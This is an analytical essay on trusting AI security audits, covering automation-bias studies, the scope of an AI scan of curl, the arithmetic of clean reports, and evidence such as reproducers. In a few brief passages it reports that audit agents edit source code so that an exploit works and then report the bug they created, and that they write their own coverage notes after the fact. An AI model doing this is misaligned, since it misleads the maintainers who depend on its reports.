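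If this carries over to audits, a scanner with many false positives makes readers respond less to its correct findings and also trust its clean reports less, even if its detection rate is excellent. Misses should have the milder effect of sending readers back to check the code themselves, but only if readers find out about them. A maintainer discovers a false positive by checking it, usually within days or weeks, whereas a miss comes to light only if somebody else finds the flaw.

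Readers mostly see only a scanner's precision, so they may trust a precise scanner too much when it reports nothing. Most of the scanner's reports to curl described real bugs, which might lead readers to trust the code it didn't flag. Yet Claude Mythos 5 missed nearly half of the known bugs in Anthropic's blind test. The claim that high precision misleads readers this way is an inference from alarm studies and needs to be tested with real audit reports.

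### A trial with security analysts

The closest test of both habits in security work involves phishing emails, which attackers disguise as legitimate ones. Employees report suspicious messages, and analysts sort the reports. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, his employer, and had each classify 25 real emails as malicious or not.

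Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the control group worked without AI. The 56 in the assisted group saw the verdict of Microsoft's triage agent on each email, with a short written justification. The emails the agent had classified as malicious came first. A third group of 59 received the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the test emails, so Bono planted two in every queue, a malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared and a harmless one that it appeared to have flagged, both with plausible justifications. He also told the assisted analysts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of the queues they saw.

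| Agent's verdict | Was it right? | Assisted analysts who gave the same answer | Control analysts who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Yes | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | No (planted) | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious | Yes | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious | No (planted) | 46% | 17% |

The assisted analysts accepted the planted false alarm only slightly more often than the control group made the same mistake unaided. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails, and Bono concludes that they were not accepting the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking. But when the agent wrongly labelled a real attack "not malicious", 46% of analysts let it through, compared with 17% of those who had no verdict.

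The evidence for the increase in missed attacks is much stronger than the evidence for the increase in accepted false alarms. Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so the percentages rest on about 50 decisions per group. The 29-point increase in missed attacks has a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 points, so there is little doubt that it is real. For the six-point increase in accepted false alarms, the interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 25, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The difference between the two effects may also be partly due to chance.

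The choice of emails also matters, because the harmless ones that the agent called malicious already looked suspicious. Nearly half of the control group judged them malicious without any prompting, compared with 35% for the other harmless emails. If the agent had called a plainly harmless email malicious, analysts might have rejected the claim, or it might have influenced them more because they would otherwise have judged the email safe.

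It was still reasonable for the analysts to listen to the agent. The assisted group missed far more of the planted attacks than the control group but made better decisions overall, because the control group wrongly condemned so many harmless emails. Bono gave four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for correctly identifying a harmless one. Each queue contained 20 emails with a "not malicious" verdict, 19 of them harmless, so an analyst who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading anything would have scored 19 points on them. The assisted group's averages work out at about 18.5, and the control group's at about 15.7.

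That conclusion depends on the penalty for a miss. With a penalty of four points, the assisted group comes out ahead, but the two groups would tie if a missed attack were about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the analysts without AI would have done better on this part of the queue. Many vulnerabilities would exceed it, such as a flaw that let attackers forge certificates for every product that uses a library. Over-reliance on a clean report does the most harm where a single miss can be catastrophic, even when the report is right 95% of the time.

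Microsoft's product closes the emails that its agent classifies as harmless, so nobody reviews them. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent's verdicts anyway and that their time is better spent elsewhere. Assuming the agent would catch 80% of attacks, he estimated that analysts working this way would have caught 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant. The design is reasonable for large volumes of routine email, though Microsoft has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

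Audit reports usually have the same design, in that they list only the findings. They may also give the reader less information. The phishing agent reached a verdict on every message and wrote down its reasons, but when an audit doesn't mention a function, the model may have examined it thoroughly or never opened it.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), a smaller security study, doesn't measure either error. In it, 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, with an AI recommendation on every alert and four styles of explanation. Nobody worked without the AI, so the results can't show whether it helped or misled them. The study's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system, so a high score could just as well indicate too much trust. The paper also doesn't report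 how often participants accepted wrong recommendations.

### Developers who read AI reviews

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found a similar narrowing of attention in an experiment on code review. The researchers planted quality problems in small Java and Python programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers worked from scratch in a third of the reviews and started from a ChatGPT review in another third. In the remaining third, they started from a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automated.

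On average, the developers kept 7.1 of the 8.8 issues ChatGPT raised. Many of those issues were legitimate, if minor, and the researchers didn't plant false ones, so this isn't clear evidence of commission errors. The developers also seem to have checked the comments. Even those who received the complete review saved no time, which Tufano and colleagues attribute to having to interpret each comment and confirm it in the code.

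What they did not do was find much else. ChatGPT's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers who started from those reviews ended with a median of 50%, and so did the developers who had no help at all. If people had searched just as well with ChatGPT's review in hand, and if their finds had been independent of its finds, the combined figure would have been

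1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 71%.

Bias may not explain all of the shortfall, because people and models may notice the same easy problems. If the developers would have found everything ChatGPT found anyway, the expected figure would be 50%. The sum also mixes an average with a median. Where people looked is better evidence of a change in behaviour. The unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371, mostly in places that ChatGPT had already marked.

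The model was GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, and most of the planted problems concerned maintainability. A better model would leave fewer problems for people to miss, but it would also give them less reason to look for any.

Studies also show that developers who write code with AI tend not to raise security if the tool doesn't. Bappy and colleagues gave 14 participants realistic tasks that never mentioned security, and only two caught a security problem. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a user profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any concerns remained and learned of a further weakness he hadn't considered. All 14 had just discussed security in an interview, but at most two mentioned it in their first prompt. The paper says in one place that none did and in another that 12 did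 not.

That study had no group without AI, so it can't show that the tool caused the neglect. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. None produced a fully secure program in either condition, and many did not realise that flaws remained. People evidently overlook a great deal even without automation. This matters when judging reliance on a clean report, because the alternative is often an unaided review that would also have missed the flaw.

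### Learning without feedback

In monitoring experiments, people soon learn whether an alarm was right, because the gauge returns to normal or the simulated engine fails, and they can adjust their trust accordingly. Audits give much less of this feedback, and recent work on advice from language models suggests that the lack of it is a serious problem.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser and then answered those five again. The researchers secretly instructed the AI adviser to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

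In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the final question, 95% adopted the answer of an adviser that had been right throughout, and 61% adopted the answer of one that had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers had chosen a final question on which the student felt unsure, so they estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. On earlier questions, where the students were more confident, the bad adviser's success rate at persuading them had fallen from 56% to 35%.

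The students who had the bad adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and said that it was often wrong. Many of them followed it anyway, so their stated trust was a poor measure of how much they relied on it.

When the researchers withheld the correct answers, people could not tell helpful advisers from unhelpful ones. Across the experiments, participants who saw the correct answers followed a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Participants who did not see them followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Trust also tended to start high and fall only as evidence of mistakes accumulated, so people who never saw such evidence had little reason to lower it.

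The experiments used general reasoning questions, and most of the participants were psychology students talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. A written audit report may be less persuasive, because in the third experiment a bare statement of the AI's answer persuaded fewer people than a conversation did. The finding about feedback is still the most likely to apply to audits, because people can't learn from advice on any subject if they can't tell whether it was right.

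Feedback on audits is very uneven. curl's maintainers reached a verdict on 45 findings in under two weeks, so they quickly learned how far to trust this scanner when it reported a vulnerability. A company that buys a scan and sends the findings to an outside supplier may wait months for an answer, and someone who reads a badge on a product page never gets one. Hardly anyone, maintainers included, can learn a scanner's detection rate from experience, because a missed vulnerability can sit in released code for years before anyone reports it. By then the supplier has replaced the model and the reader has forgotten the clean report.

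Outside the laboratory, people may start with too little trust in AI rather than too much. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 people, mostly software engineering students and researchers, who had spent about 15 minutes with a tool that drafts literature reviews. Asked how much they trusted its output without further human checking, 22 gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 and 19 gave a rating of 1 or 2. The study did not observe whether they would actually skip the checks. Open-source maintainers who had just spent a year rejecting worthless AI reports probably began with much less trust, and their more likely mistake was to dismiss good reports when those started to arrive.

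### Expertise, workload and accountability

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four negative results came from experts doing work that resembled their own. Three more studies of such experts did find a bias, but on much weaker evidence. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier research may have arisen because participants had no incentive to check the automated judgements. Its exact numbers are unreliable, because its breakdown of the nine positive studies adds up to ten.

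Bono's trial fits only half of this explanation. His analysts were professionals doing a familiar task, and they earned $35 to $85 depending on their speed and accuracy. They showed no clear sign of accepting more false accusations, but they missed many more attacks when the agent had dismissed them. Expertise and incentives may make people examine what the machine reports but do much less to make them examine what it dismisses. One trial isn't enough to establish that, and paying for speed as well as accuracy may have encouraged analysts to move on quickly.

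Different kinds of expertise can also have different effects. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built a small web application without AI, with the free version of Gemini or with the paid version. Among the 138 whose programs worked, the average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Programming experience improved the score, with an increase of one standard deviation raising the odds of avoiding each type of flaw by 23% or 43%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct. Security experience had no significant effect, and developers who had it scored slightly lower.

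The breakdown by type of flaw is more informative than the averages. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those who used Gemini. But about 95% of the programs in both groups were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website triggers actions in a logged-in user's account. Gemini did not make up for most of its users' failure to deal with this danger. One participant admitted trusting its code because they didn't know enough about security to recognise a problem.

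Earlier experiments on the same question disagree. Jost and colleagues cite one in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code, another in which students with AI had at most 10% more security bugs, and a third in which Copilot users did better on the harder of two problems. The studies used different models, tasks and types of participants, which probably explains the conflict. The pilot study in *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) adds almost nothing yet. Eight doctoral students repaired vulnerabilities with and without a language model, and the only two repairs that passed the ordinary tests but left the code insecure came from people working without the model. The researchers had predicted the opposite and plan a study with 60 developers.

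It is also unclear whether experienced people check more or just feel differently about checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 scientists' accounts of a programming task they had done with AI. Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the tool than in themselves, and experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves, but both groups described much the same checks. Over half of the accounts mentioned running the code, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned a review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their own evaluation had no reliable connection with the checks they reported, but it rose with their confidence in the tool and in themselves. A reader can therefore infer little about how a security team vetted an audit from the team's stated confidence in its vetting.

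Bappy and colleagues likewise found that whether engineers had entered the profession before or after AI tools arrived did not predict who caught the flaws. But only two of the 14 people caught them, so the study could hardly have detected a difference.

The evidence on workload is mostly older or indirect. Parasuraman and Manzey predict that complacency will be worst among people juggling several tasks, as most volunteer maintainers do. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI more when its output took more effort to check. In Jost's experiment, the security of developers' code was not significantly related to how demanding they found the task. This doesn't contradict the prediction, which is about competing tasks rather than a single hard one. A direct test would give maintainers the same findings in quiet and busy weeks and compare their verdicts.

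Accountability affects how maintainers treat reported findings differently from how they treat code the audit missed. One engineer in Bappy's study was satisfied with the AI's code during the session but said he would not have been in his actual job, so laboratory studies may overstate how readily people accept work they would have to answer for. Maintainers usually have to answer for how they handle the audit findings they receive, because each sender expects a reply and a wrong decision leaves a public record. Nobody sends them a message or sets a deadline for code the scanner didn't mention. A conscientious maintainer could therefore respond carefully to every report and still never return to the parts of the program that the audit missed.

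## What does a stated audit scope tell the reader?

A maintainer who wants to look beyond the reported findings needs to know what the auditor didn't examine. The report's scope statement should list this, along with what the auditor did examine, in which version and by what method.

The May 2026 Mythos scan of curl is a good example. Its report lists five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and also describes at length the code in which the model found nothing. The full report is public as *curl security review log* (2026) by bagder, which is Stenberg's GitHub username. Other people kept searching the same code over the summer, so readers can compare what the model reported as clean with what was found later.

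### What a scope statement should contain

Each item in the table prevents a particular wrong inference. The last column shows how the curl report handled it.

| Item | Wrong inference it prevents | In the curl report |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version or commit | The result applies to whichever copy I run | One commit, with every code link fixed to it |
| Components covered and skipped | The audit covered everything | A 35-item checklist, but no list of unread files |
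| Flaw classes sought | No findings means no flaws of any kind | Eight classes, drawn from curl's 188 earlier CVEs |
| Configuration | The result holds for every build | A few named test builds; the rest was reading |
| Method and model | All audits involve the same work | Method described; model named only in the posting's title |
| Time or compute spent | A quick look was a thorough one | Not given |
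| Threat model | A bug the audit set aside is harmless to everyone | curl's disclosure policy, with four bugs set aside under it |
| Date | Nothing relevant has come to light since | Started 6 May 2026 |
| Who reviewed the output | Somebody independent confirmed it | The model rechecked its own findings |

The version matters because code changes quickly. The log records 1,837 commits to curl in the previous six months, around ten a day, so the audited version was out of date almost at once. Builds of the same version also differ, because curl can use any of several libraries for encrypted connections. The model tested five of these libraries against seven deliberately odd certificates. Four rejected a certificate that listed an IP address as if it were a domain name, but the fifth, mbedTLS, accepted it. A clean result on that check for one of the other four would therefore not apply to a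 build that uses mbedTLS.

A stated scope should also include a tenth item, the severity below which the auditor doesn't report findings. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, Peter Stöckli of GitHub says his team generally filters out lower-severity findings before it contacts a project. This spares maintainers some work, but a project that hears nothing from the team can't conclude that it has no minor flaws.

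### "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found"

That sentence appears in the summary of the curl report. Memory-safety flaws are errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory or using memory the program has already released, and some let an attacker take over the program. A reader who knows that the scan covered 178,000 lines in two directories could easily think the sentence applies to every line.

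In bagder's log, however, the sentence refers to the first of three phases. In that phase the model read about 64,000 lines in some 55 files and searched the library directory for known dangerous patterns. The 178,000 lines are the size of the code, and the model read about 36% of them closely. (The log also puts the main source files, without headers, at 123,000 lines, which would make the share 52%.)

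The model also had to satisfy five conditions before it recorded a finding. For example, it had to trace the dangerous value back to outside input and show that no earlier check would stop it. Doubtful cases went into a separate list. This kind of filter reduces false positives, but it also excludes real flaws that the model can't prove. The sentence therefore supports only the claim that, during the first phase and on one commit, the model recorded no memory error that met its own standard.

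The stated scope doesn't describe the rest of the report very well. The fifth finding, from the third phase, describes how two threads could release the same piece of memory twice, or how one could use an entry that the other had just released. Both are memory errors, yet the report lists the finding under "logic bugs (no memory corruption)". That label contradicts the description even if the finding is wrong, which it may be, since curl accepted only one of the five findings and Stenberg didn't identify which.

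The first phase marked connection reuse as "clean", with one item left for further analysis. (curl saves time by reusing an open connection, which is dangerous if the second transfer has stricter security settings than the first.) Here "clean" meant only that one kind of search had found nothing. Three of the five findings were in that area, and the later phases produced them because they used a different method.

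### What turned up later

The log also lists curl's main HTTP/2 file as clean. HTTP/2 is a protocol that runs several transfers over one connection. At least three memory-safety flaws have since been found in curl's HTTP/2 support, all of which were present when the scan ran.

Two of the flaws were minor, and both require options that few applications use. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) describes one that had been in the code since version 7.88.0 and that a researcher reported on 20 May, two weeks after the scan. curl's *HTTP/2 server push UAF* (2026) describes the other, which had been there since version 7.44.0 and became known in August.

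Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, calls the third flaw one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. A malicious server can interrupt an upload so that curl keeps a pointer to a transfer it has already discarded. The server can then place its own data where the transfer was and get curl to run code, though a crash is more likely. According to Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2, která umožňuje spustit kód*, the flaw affects versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so it was there in May. A researcher at Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner and reported it in September.

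The model's review addressed this kind of danger. Its entry on the HTTP/2 file records that curl clears the pointer to a transfer before releasing the transfer, but evidently this doesn't always happen. Stenberg doesn't attribute the mistake to a particular file, so it may lie in how several parts of the program interact, and a file-by-file review is badly suited to catching that kind of mistake.

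The faulty reasoning is easier to see in another case. The model checked how curl handles a dot at the end of a hostname, as in "example.co.uk.", and found that curl doesn't remove the dot when handling cookies. It classed this as safe on the grounds that the dot could only make curl's matching stricter. But curl also uses an outside library to check whether a name such as "co.uk" is a public suffix, for which no site may set cookies, and that check failed when the name ended in a dot. A site could therefore set a cookie for every address under "co.uk.". Stenberg recounts that curl fixed this as a vulnerability in June, along with two other problems involving trailing dots.

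The log records a similar pass for curl's private-key settings, on the grounds that they were tied to a certificate setting that curl already compared. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932* lists a low-severity authentication bypass that involves private-key options and dates back to version 7.7. This suggests the reasoning was wrong here too.

In each of these misses, the model had looked in the right areas and listed them as covered, but reached the wrong conclusion. A list of files alone would not have shown this, but a sentence of reasoning beside each "clean" verdict gives an expert something to dispute.

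The misses still don't establish a poor detection rate, because a scanner that finds half of all flaws would miss three in a row one time in eight. The first release after the scan fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, and one of them was expected to come from the scan. But some of the others may already have been known by 6 May, or may have been outside what the model searched for.

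### Can anyone check an AI's account of its coverage?

The figure of 64,000 lines comes from the system whose thoroughness is in question. According to the method note, the main session assigned the reading to subagents, other instances of a language model working in parallel, and then checked each candidate finding against the source. The note doesn't mention rechecking the files in which the subagents found nothing. If those files weren't rechecked, the negative results were checked less than the positive ones, although a reader who relies on a clean report depends entirely on the negative results.

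The software around the model could provide better evidence of what the model read. A model can't open a file by itself, so it sends a request and the software fetches the text. The software can log the file name and line numbers each time, including for subagents. If an auditor published that log, anyone could compare it with the files in the audited commit and find the lines that never reached the model. The curl report has a detailed work log, but it was written by the model, not recorded by the software.

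Even a perfect access log would show only that the text reached the model, not that the model analyzed every line. Someone could test the model's coverage by planting known flaws in the code before the scan and counting how many the model reports. The result would apply mainly to flaws like the planted ones.

Outsiders can spot-check the existing log in the meantime. Its entries mention many small details that a reader can look up in the audited version, such as a limit of five on the number of encodings a server may stack. A correct detail is reasonable evidence that the model saw that line, though curl's code is public and the model may have remembered it from training. The entry on peer.c is more convincing because that file was one day old and no model could have learned it beforehand.

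### What counts as a finding depends on the threat model

Stöckli gives the example of a library function that runs commands. This is a vulnerability if the commands run as a side effect, but not if running them is the function's purpose. An attacker can exploit the vulnerability if untrusted data can reach the function.

The curl report took its threat model from the project's disclosure policy, which treats the command line and configuration files as trusted. The report therefore excluded a real bug in which a configuration file with 150,000 lines crashes the program. That exclusion makes sense for someone who writes their own configuration files, but not for a company that lets customers upload them. Such a company can find the bug only because the report lists what it excluded and why.

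The model used a policy document but still reported documented limitations as vulnerabilities. When it checked the documentation, it found that the manual restricts the options in its first finding to two encryption libraries. It reported the finding anyway, on the grounds that curl silently accepts the options with other libraries. Stenberg thinks a documented problem is probably not a vulnerability.

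The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes the largest public example of threat-model scoping. The foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 repositories over three days in August 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. Beforehand, 75 project committees with more than 180 repositories had signed up to prepare threat models. Each committee described its important components, the boundaries that are supposed to hold, and the assumptions it didn't want to reopen, including what the project trusts by design, what it leaves to whoever operates the software, and what is out of scope. The foundation's security team checked that each threat model was correct and matched the code.

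Scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than scanning without one, because the model did less work rediscovering documented design decisions. Maintainers could also limit the findings to those within the threat model. The foundation reports few false positives but gives no counts, so the effect on precision is unknown. It is also looking for ways to remove more findings that the threat models already cover, which suggests that some were still reported.

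If a project wrongly declares an input trusted, this kind of scoping removes every flaw that depends on that input from the results, and the report looks cleaner. The security team's review is a safeguard against this. GitHub relies more on its AI agents to list a program's entry points and their purpose. Its researchers sometimes add information and seldom discard the result. Readers should therefore ask who wrote the threat model as well as what is in it, and shouldn't compare the number of findings in audits that used different threat models.

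### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have standard terms for how much work supports a conclusion. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion that the statement under review is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error. A limited assurance report must summarise the work done and warn readers that the level of assurance is substantially lower than for reasonable assurance.

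The distinction is useful for reading the AI audits discussed here, although they are not assurance engagements. "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" is worded as a limited conclusion, and in the full log it appears next to the summary of work that such a conclusion needs. A few paragraphs later is the claim that curl's defences close whole classes of bugs "systematically". This claim is closer to a positive opinion about the code, and the later discoveries show that the audit work was not enough to support it.

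The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2008 guide to security testing, SP 800-115, includes a template for rules of engagement, which the tester and the client agree on before work begins. The template has a section for assumptions and limitations. SP 800-115 also points out that tests tend to be narrow because time is short, while attackers can take as long as they like. Agreeing on the limits in advance also keeps the tester from defining the scope afterwards to match whatever got done, which an AI system can do if it writes its own coverage note at the end of a scan.

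### How much is a clean report worth?

Suppose that 30 out of 100 similar programs contain a serious flaw, and that an audit detects 60% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. It finds the flaw in 18 programs and misses it in 12. The 70 sound programs also get clean reports, which makes 82 clean reports in all, and 12 of those (about 15%) are wrong. In general, if *p* is the chance of a serious flaw before the audit and *d* is the detection rate, the chance that remains after a clean report is

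*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

For a kind of flaw that the audit didn't look for, *d* is zero and the chance stays at 30%. The same is true of code that the developers added after the audited commit.

| Detection rate | Chance of a serious flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0% (outside the scope) | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

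The audit would need a detection rate of about 88% to bring the chance below 5%, and suppliers seldom publish their detection rates. The best blind result in Anthropic's test on known logic bugs was 52%. That rate would leave a 17% chance, with a range of 11% to 23% because the test was small.

Incomplete coverage lowers the detection rate. If an auditor closely reads 36% of a program, finds 60% of the flaws there and finds none elsewhere, the overall detection rate is about 22%. A clean report then reduces the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to only 25%. This calculation underestimates the curl scan, which started with the riskier code and searched more widely for patterns, but it shows why a report should state how much of the code was examined.

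Assuming no false alarms makes clean reports look slightly more reliable than they are. If the audit wrongly flags one in five of the 70 sound programs, only 56 get a clean report. The 12 reports that missed a flaw then make up 18% of the 68 clean reports.

Repeating a scan helps less when the scanner finds some flaws much less reliably than others. Suppose it finds half of all serious flaws 90% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. After one clean report, the chance that a serious flaw remains is still 15%. A second clean report would cut that to 6% if every flaw were equally easy to find, but here it cuts it only to 10%. The flaws that the first scan misses are mostly the ones this scanner is bad at finding, so it could keep producing clean reports for years while those flaws remain.

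### Badges and short labels

A short summary or badge can easily leave out an audit's scope. This happened to the curl report within days, when Stenberg's May post quoted "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" without the words that tied it to the first phase. He was not trying to flatter the model, whose reputation he attributed mainly to marketing. On 2 July he added a link to the full report, where readers could see the missing context.

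A badge on a software marketplace leaves out more of the audit's scope. For example, a marketplace for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do, might scan version 1.0 of a skill for known malware and put a green tick on its page. The developer then releases version 1.1 with a careless script that exposes users' files. A user who still sees the tick may assume that the scan covered the new version and looked for accidental flaws as well as malware. Both assumptions are wrong, and the scan's detection rate for this flaw is zero. A better badge would show the version, the date and the kind of flaw sought, link to the full scope, and disappear when the developer releases an update.

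Readers may not notice those details. No experiment seems to have compared how people use an AI audit report with and without a scope statement. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because many of Bono's phishing analysts let an attack through despite his warning about the agent's error rates. But a statement that a particular file was never examined may be easier to act on than a warning about accuracy, because the reader knows where to look.

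Where an AI-written report lists its omissions probably matters too, since these reports now run to hundreds of lines by Stenberg's account. In the curl report, a note near the end of the work log discloses that the model skipped a full fuzzing run because the build would have taken hours. The checklist entry higher up mentions only a "basic profile" and no new gaps. An experiment could give maintainers two versions of such a report, one with the omissions at the top and one with them at the end, and record which code they examine themselves.

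## Which evidence lets a reader check a finding?

Readers need evidence links to judge whether a particular finding is right, because a scope statement only shows what the audit covered. An evidence link is anything attached to a finding that lets someone trace or test it, from a paragraph of explanation to a fix that the project has already released. Checking some links takes minutes and removes much of the doubt about the finding, while checking others requires repeating much of the audit.

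### From explanation to accepted fix

The table starts with the weakest evidence and ends with the strongest, although the order is only approximate.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What checking it takes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose explanation | What the auditor claims | Repeating the analysis | Any step in the argument |
| Code location | The code in question exists | Opening the file | The code may be harmless in context |
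| Traced data flow | A possible route from outside input to the flaw | Following every step | A check along the way may block the input |
| Crash log | A program failed on some occasion | Reading it and taking it on trust | The build or the input may be unrealistic |
| Reproducer | The failure happens on the reader's own copy | Building the program and running a test | An attacker may be unable to cause it, or it may not matter |
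| Reproduction by an outside party | Somebody besides the reporter saw the failure | Finding out who they are and what they did | They may share the reporter's assumptions |
| Accepted fix | The maintainers thought the code worth changing | Reading the change or the release notes | The flaw may be an ordinary bug, or the fix may be incomplete |

Accepted fixes and reproductions by outside parties are the most useful evidence for downstream users, because other people have done the work and the reader has little left to do. They arrive last, though, so a maintainer who opens a new report usually has neither.

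A program can easily confirm a code location. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains how the company audits its own software with AI agents. Ordinary code first confirms that the files cited in a finding exist and that the attached test and patch are well formed. These checks catch invented references, but they don't catch a wrong claim about a real line of code.

A traced data flow takes longer to check because a single overlooked safeguard anywhere on the route makes the finding wrong. Traditional tools can't settle whether the finding is correct. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared the reports of two popular static analysers with code labelled as vulnerable or secure. Only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the labels.

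A reproducer lets the reader repeat a run that a crash log only describes. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, GitHub decided in May 2026 that submissions to its bug bounty must include a working proof of concept and show a concrete security impact. Asking for both makes sense, because a reproducer can run as intended without showing a real vulnerability. Cloudflare warns that an agent will edit the source code until its exploit works and then report the bug it created. An agent may also write a test showing that a function for running commands does run commands, or build an exploit that assumes an unrealistic attacker.

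Cloudflare runs every reproducer against an untouched copy of the code, so an agent can't pass off a bug it introduced itself. Readers can do the same by downloading the named version directly from the project. They should run the reproducer on an isolated machine because it is untrusted code. No mechanical test exists for whether a finding assumes an implausible attacker. Cloudflare requires the agent to state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses before it can file a finding, which at least gives a reviewer specific claims to dispute.

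A genuine reproducer may still cover only part of a program. In Cloudflare's example, an agent compiles a parsing loop of about thirty lines, runs it with memory protection switched on, and shows that it reads data from the wrong place. This is good evidence that the loop is faulty, but it doesn't show that the full program ever gives the loop input that triggers the fault, or that an outsider could make it do so. That depends on how the software is deployed, which often only its operator knows. Cloudflare's pipeline therefore checks deployment and configuration records at a later stage. Cloudflare also offers customers a service that shows whether vulnerable code is on a route with live traffic, so it has a commercial reason to stress this kind of evidence.

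Cloudflare treats any finding without a working reproducer as fake. This rule saves a lot of time, but it would have excluded the nonce flaw in wolfSSL's ARIA encryption, which the outside firm Calif confirmed without a reproducer. A missing reproducer is a reason to give a finding lower priority, but it is weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist.

An outside reproduction adds more when the outsider builds a new test than when they rerun the reporter's script. Rerunning the script on the reporter's set-up mainly rules out fabrication. Building a new test from the description and running it on an ordinary installation also checks the reporter's assumptions about how people use the software.

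An accepted fix shows that the maintainers agreed the code needed changing, but they may not have considered the flaw a vulnerability. curl's maintainers, for example, fixed many of OSS Scanner's findings as ordinary bugs. A security advisory published in addition to the fix shows that the maintainers did consider the flaw a vulnerability. A patch that the scanner proposes is much weaker evidence than an accepted fix, since one patch suggested for curl would have created a vulnerability.

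### A memory error and a missing access check

Running code settles some findings much better than others, and the certificate-copying flaw in wolfSSL is one it settles well. A programmer can open the function and compare the length it checks with the length it copies. Tracing the data flow takes more work, because the data passes through whatever application uses the library.

An oversized certificate is enough to reproduce this flaw. With a memory checker on, the program stops when it writes past the end of the memory block. No program should do that, so the reader can recognize the error without knowing what wolfSSL is for. Both Calif and the maintainers accepted the flaw as real, and anyone can run the maintainers' test on the old and new versions.

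By then there was little doubt that the flaw existed, but its importance was still uncertain because Claude and Calif rated its severity differently. A company that uses wolfSSL would also have to examine its own build and product, which the reproducer doesn't test.

In an invented access-control finding, an audit of an online invoicing service claims that a logged-in user can open someone else's invoice. The explanation is that the function for editing invoices checks who owns them, but the function for viewing them does not. A model could plausibly find this. Peter Stöckli of GitHub told Help Net Security that language models are especially good at spotting inconsistencies, such as an access check missing on one endpoint but present on similar ones.

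The code location is less informative than it was for wolfSSL, where the faulty copy was visible in the function. Here the alleged fault is a missing check, but the check could be outside the function, in a shared layer that runs before it, in the database, or in a gateway in front of the whole service. To confirm that the check is missing, the reader has to search every place it might be.

Exploiting this class of flaw leaves no crash log, because the server doesn't crash and records a successful request that looks like any other. A reproducer is possible but needs more preparation. InfoQ (2026), describing a scanner that Cloudflare built for these flaws, explains that an owner must create a resource on the server before a second user can try to reach it with their own valid credentials. Scanners that treat each request separately have difficulty recreating this sequence.

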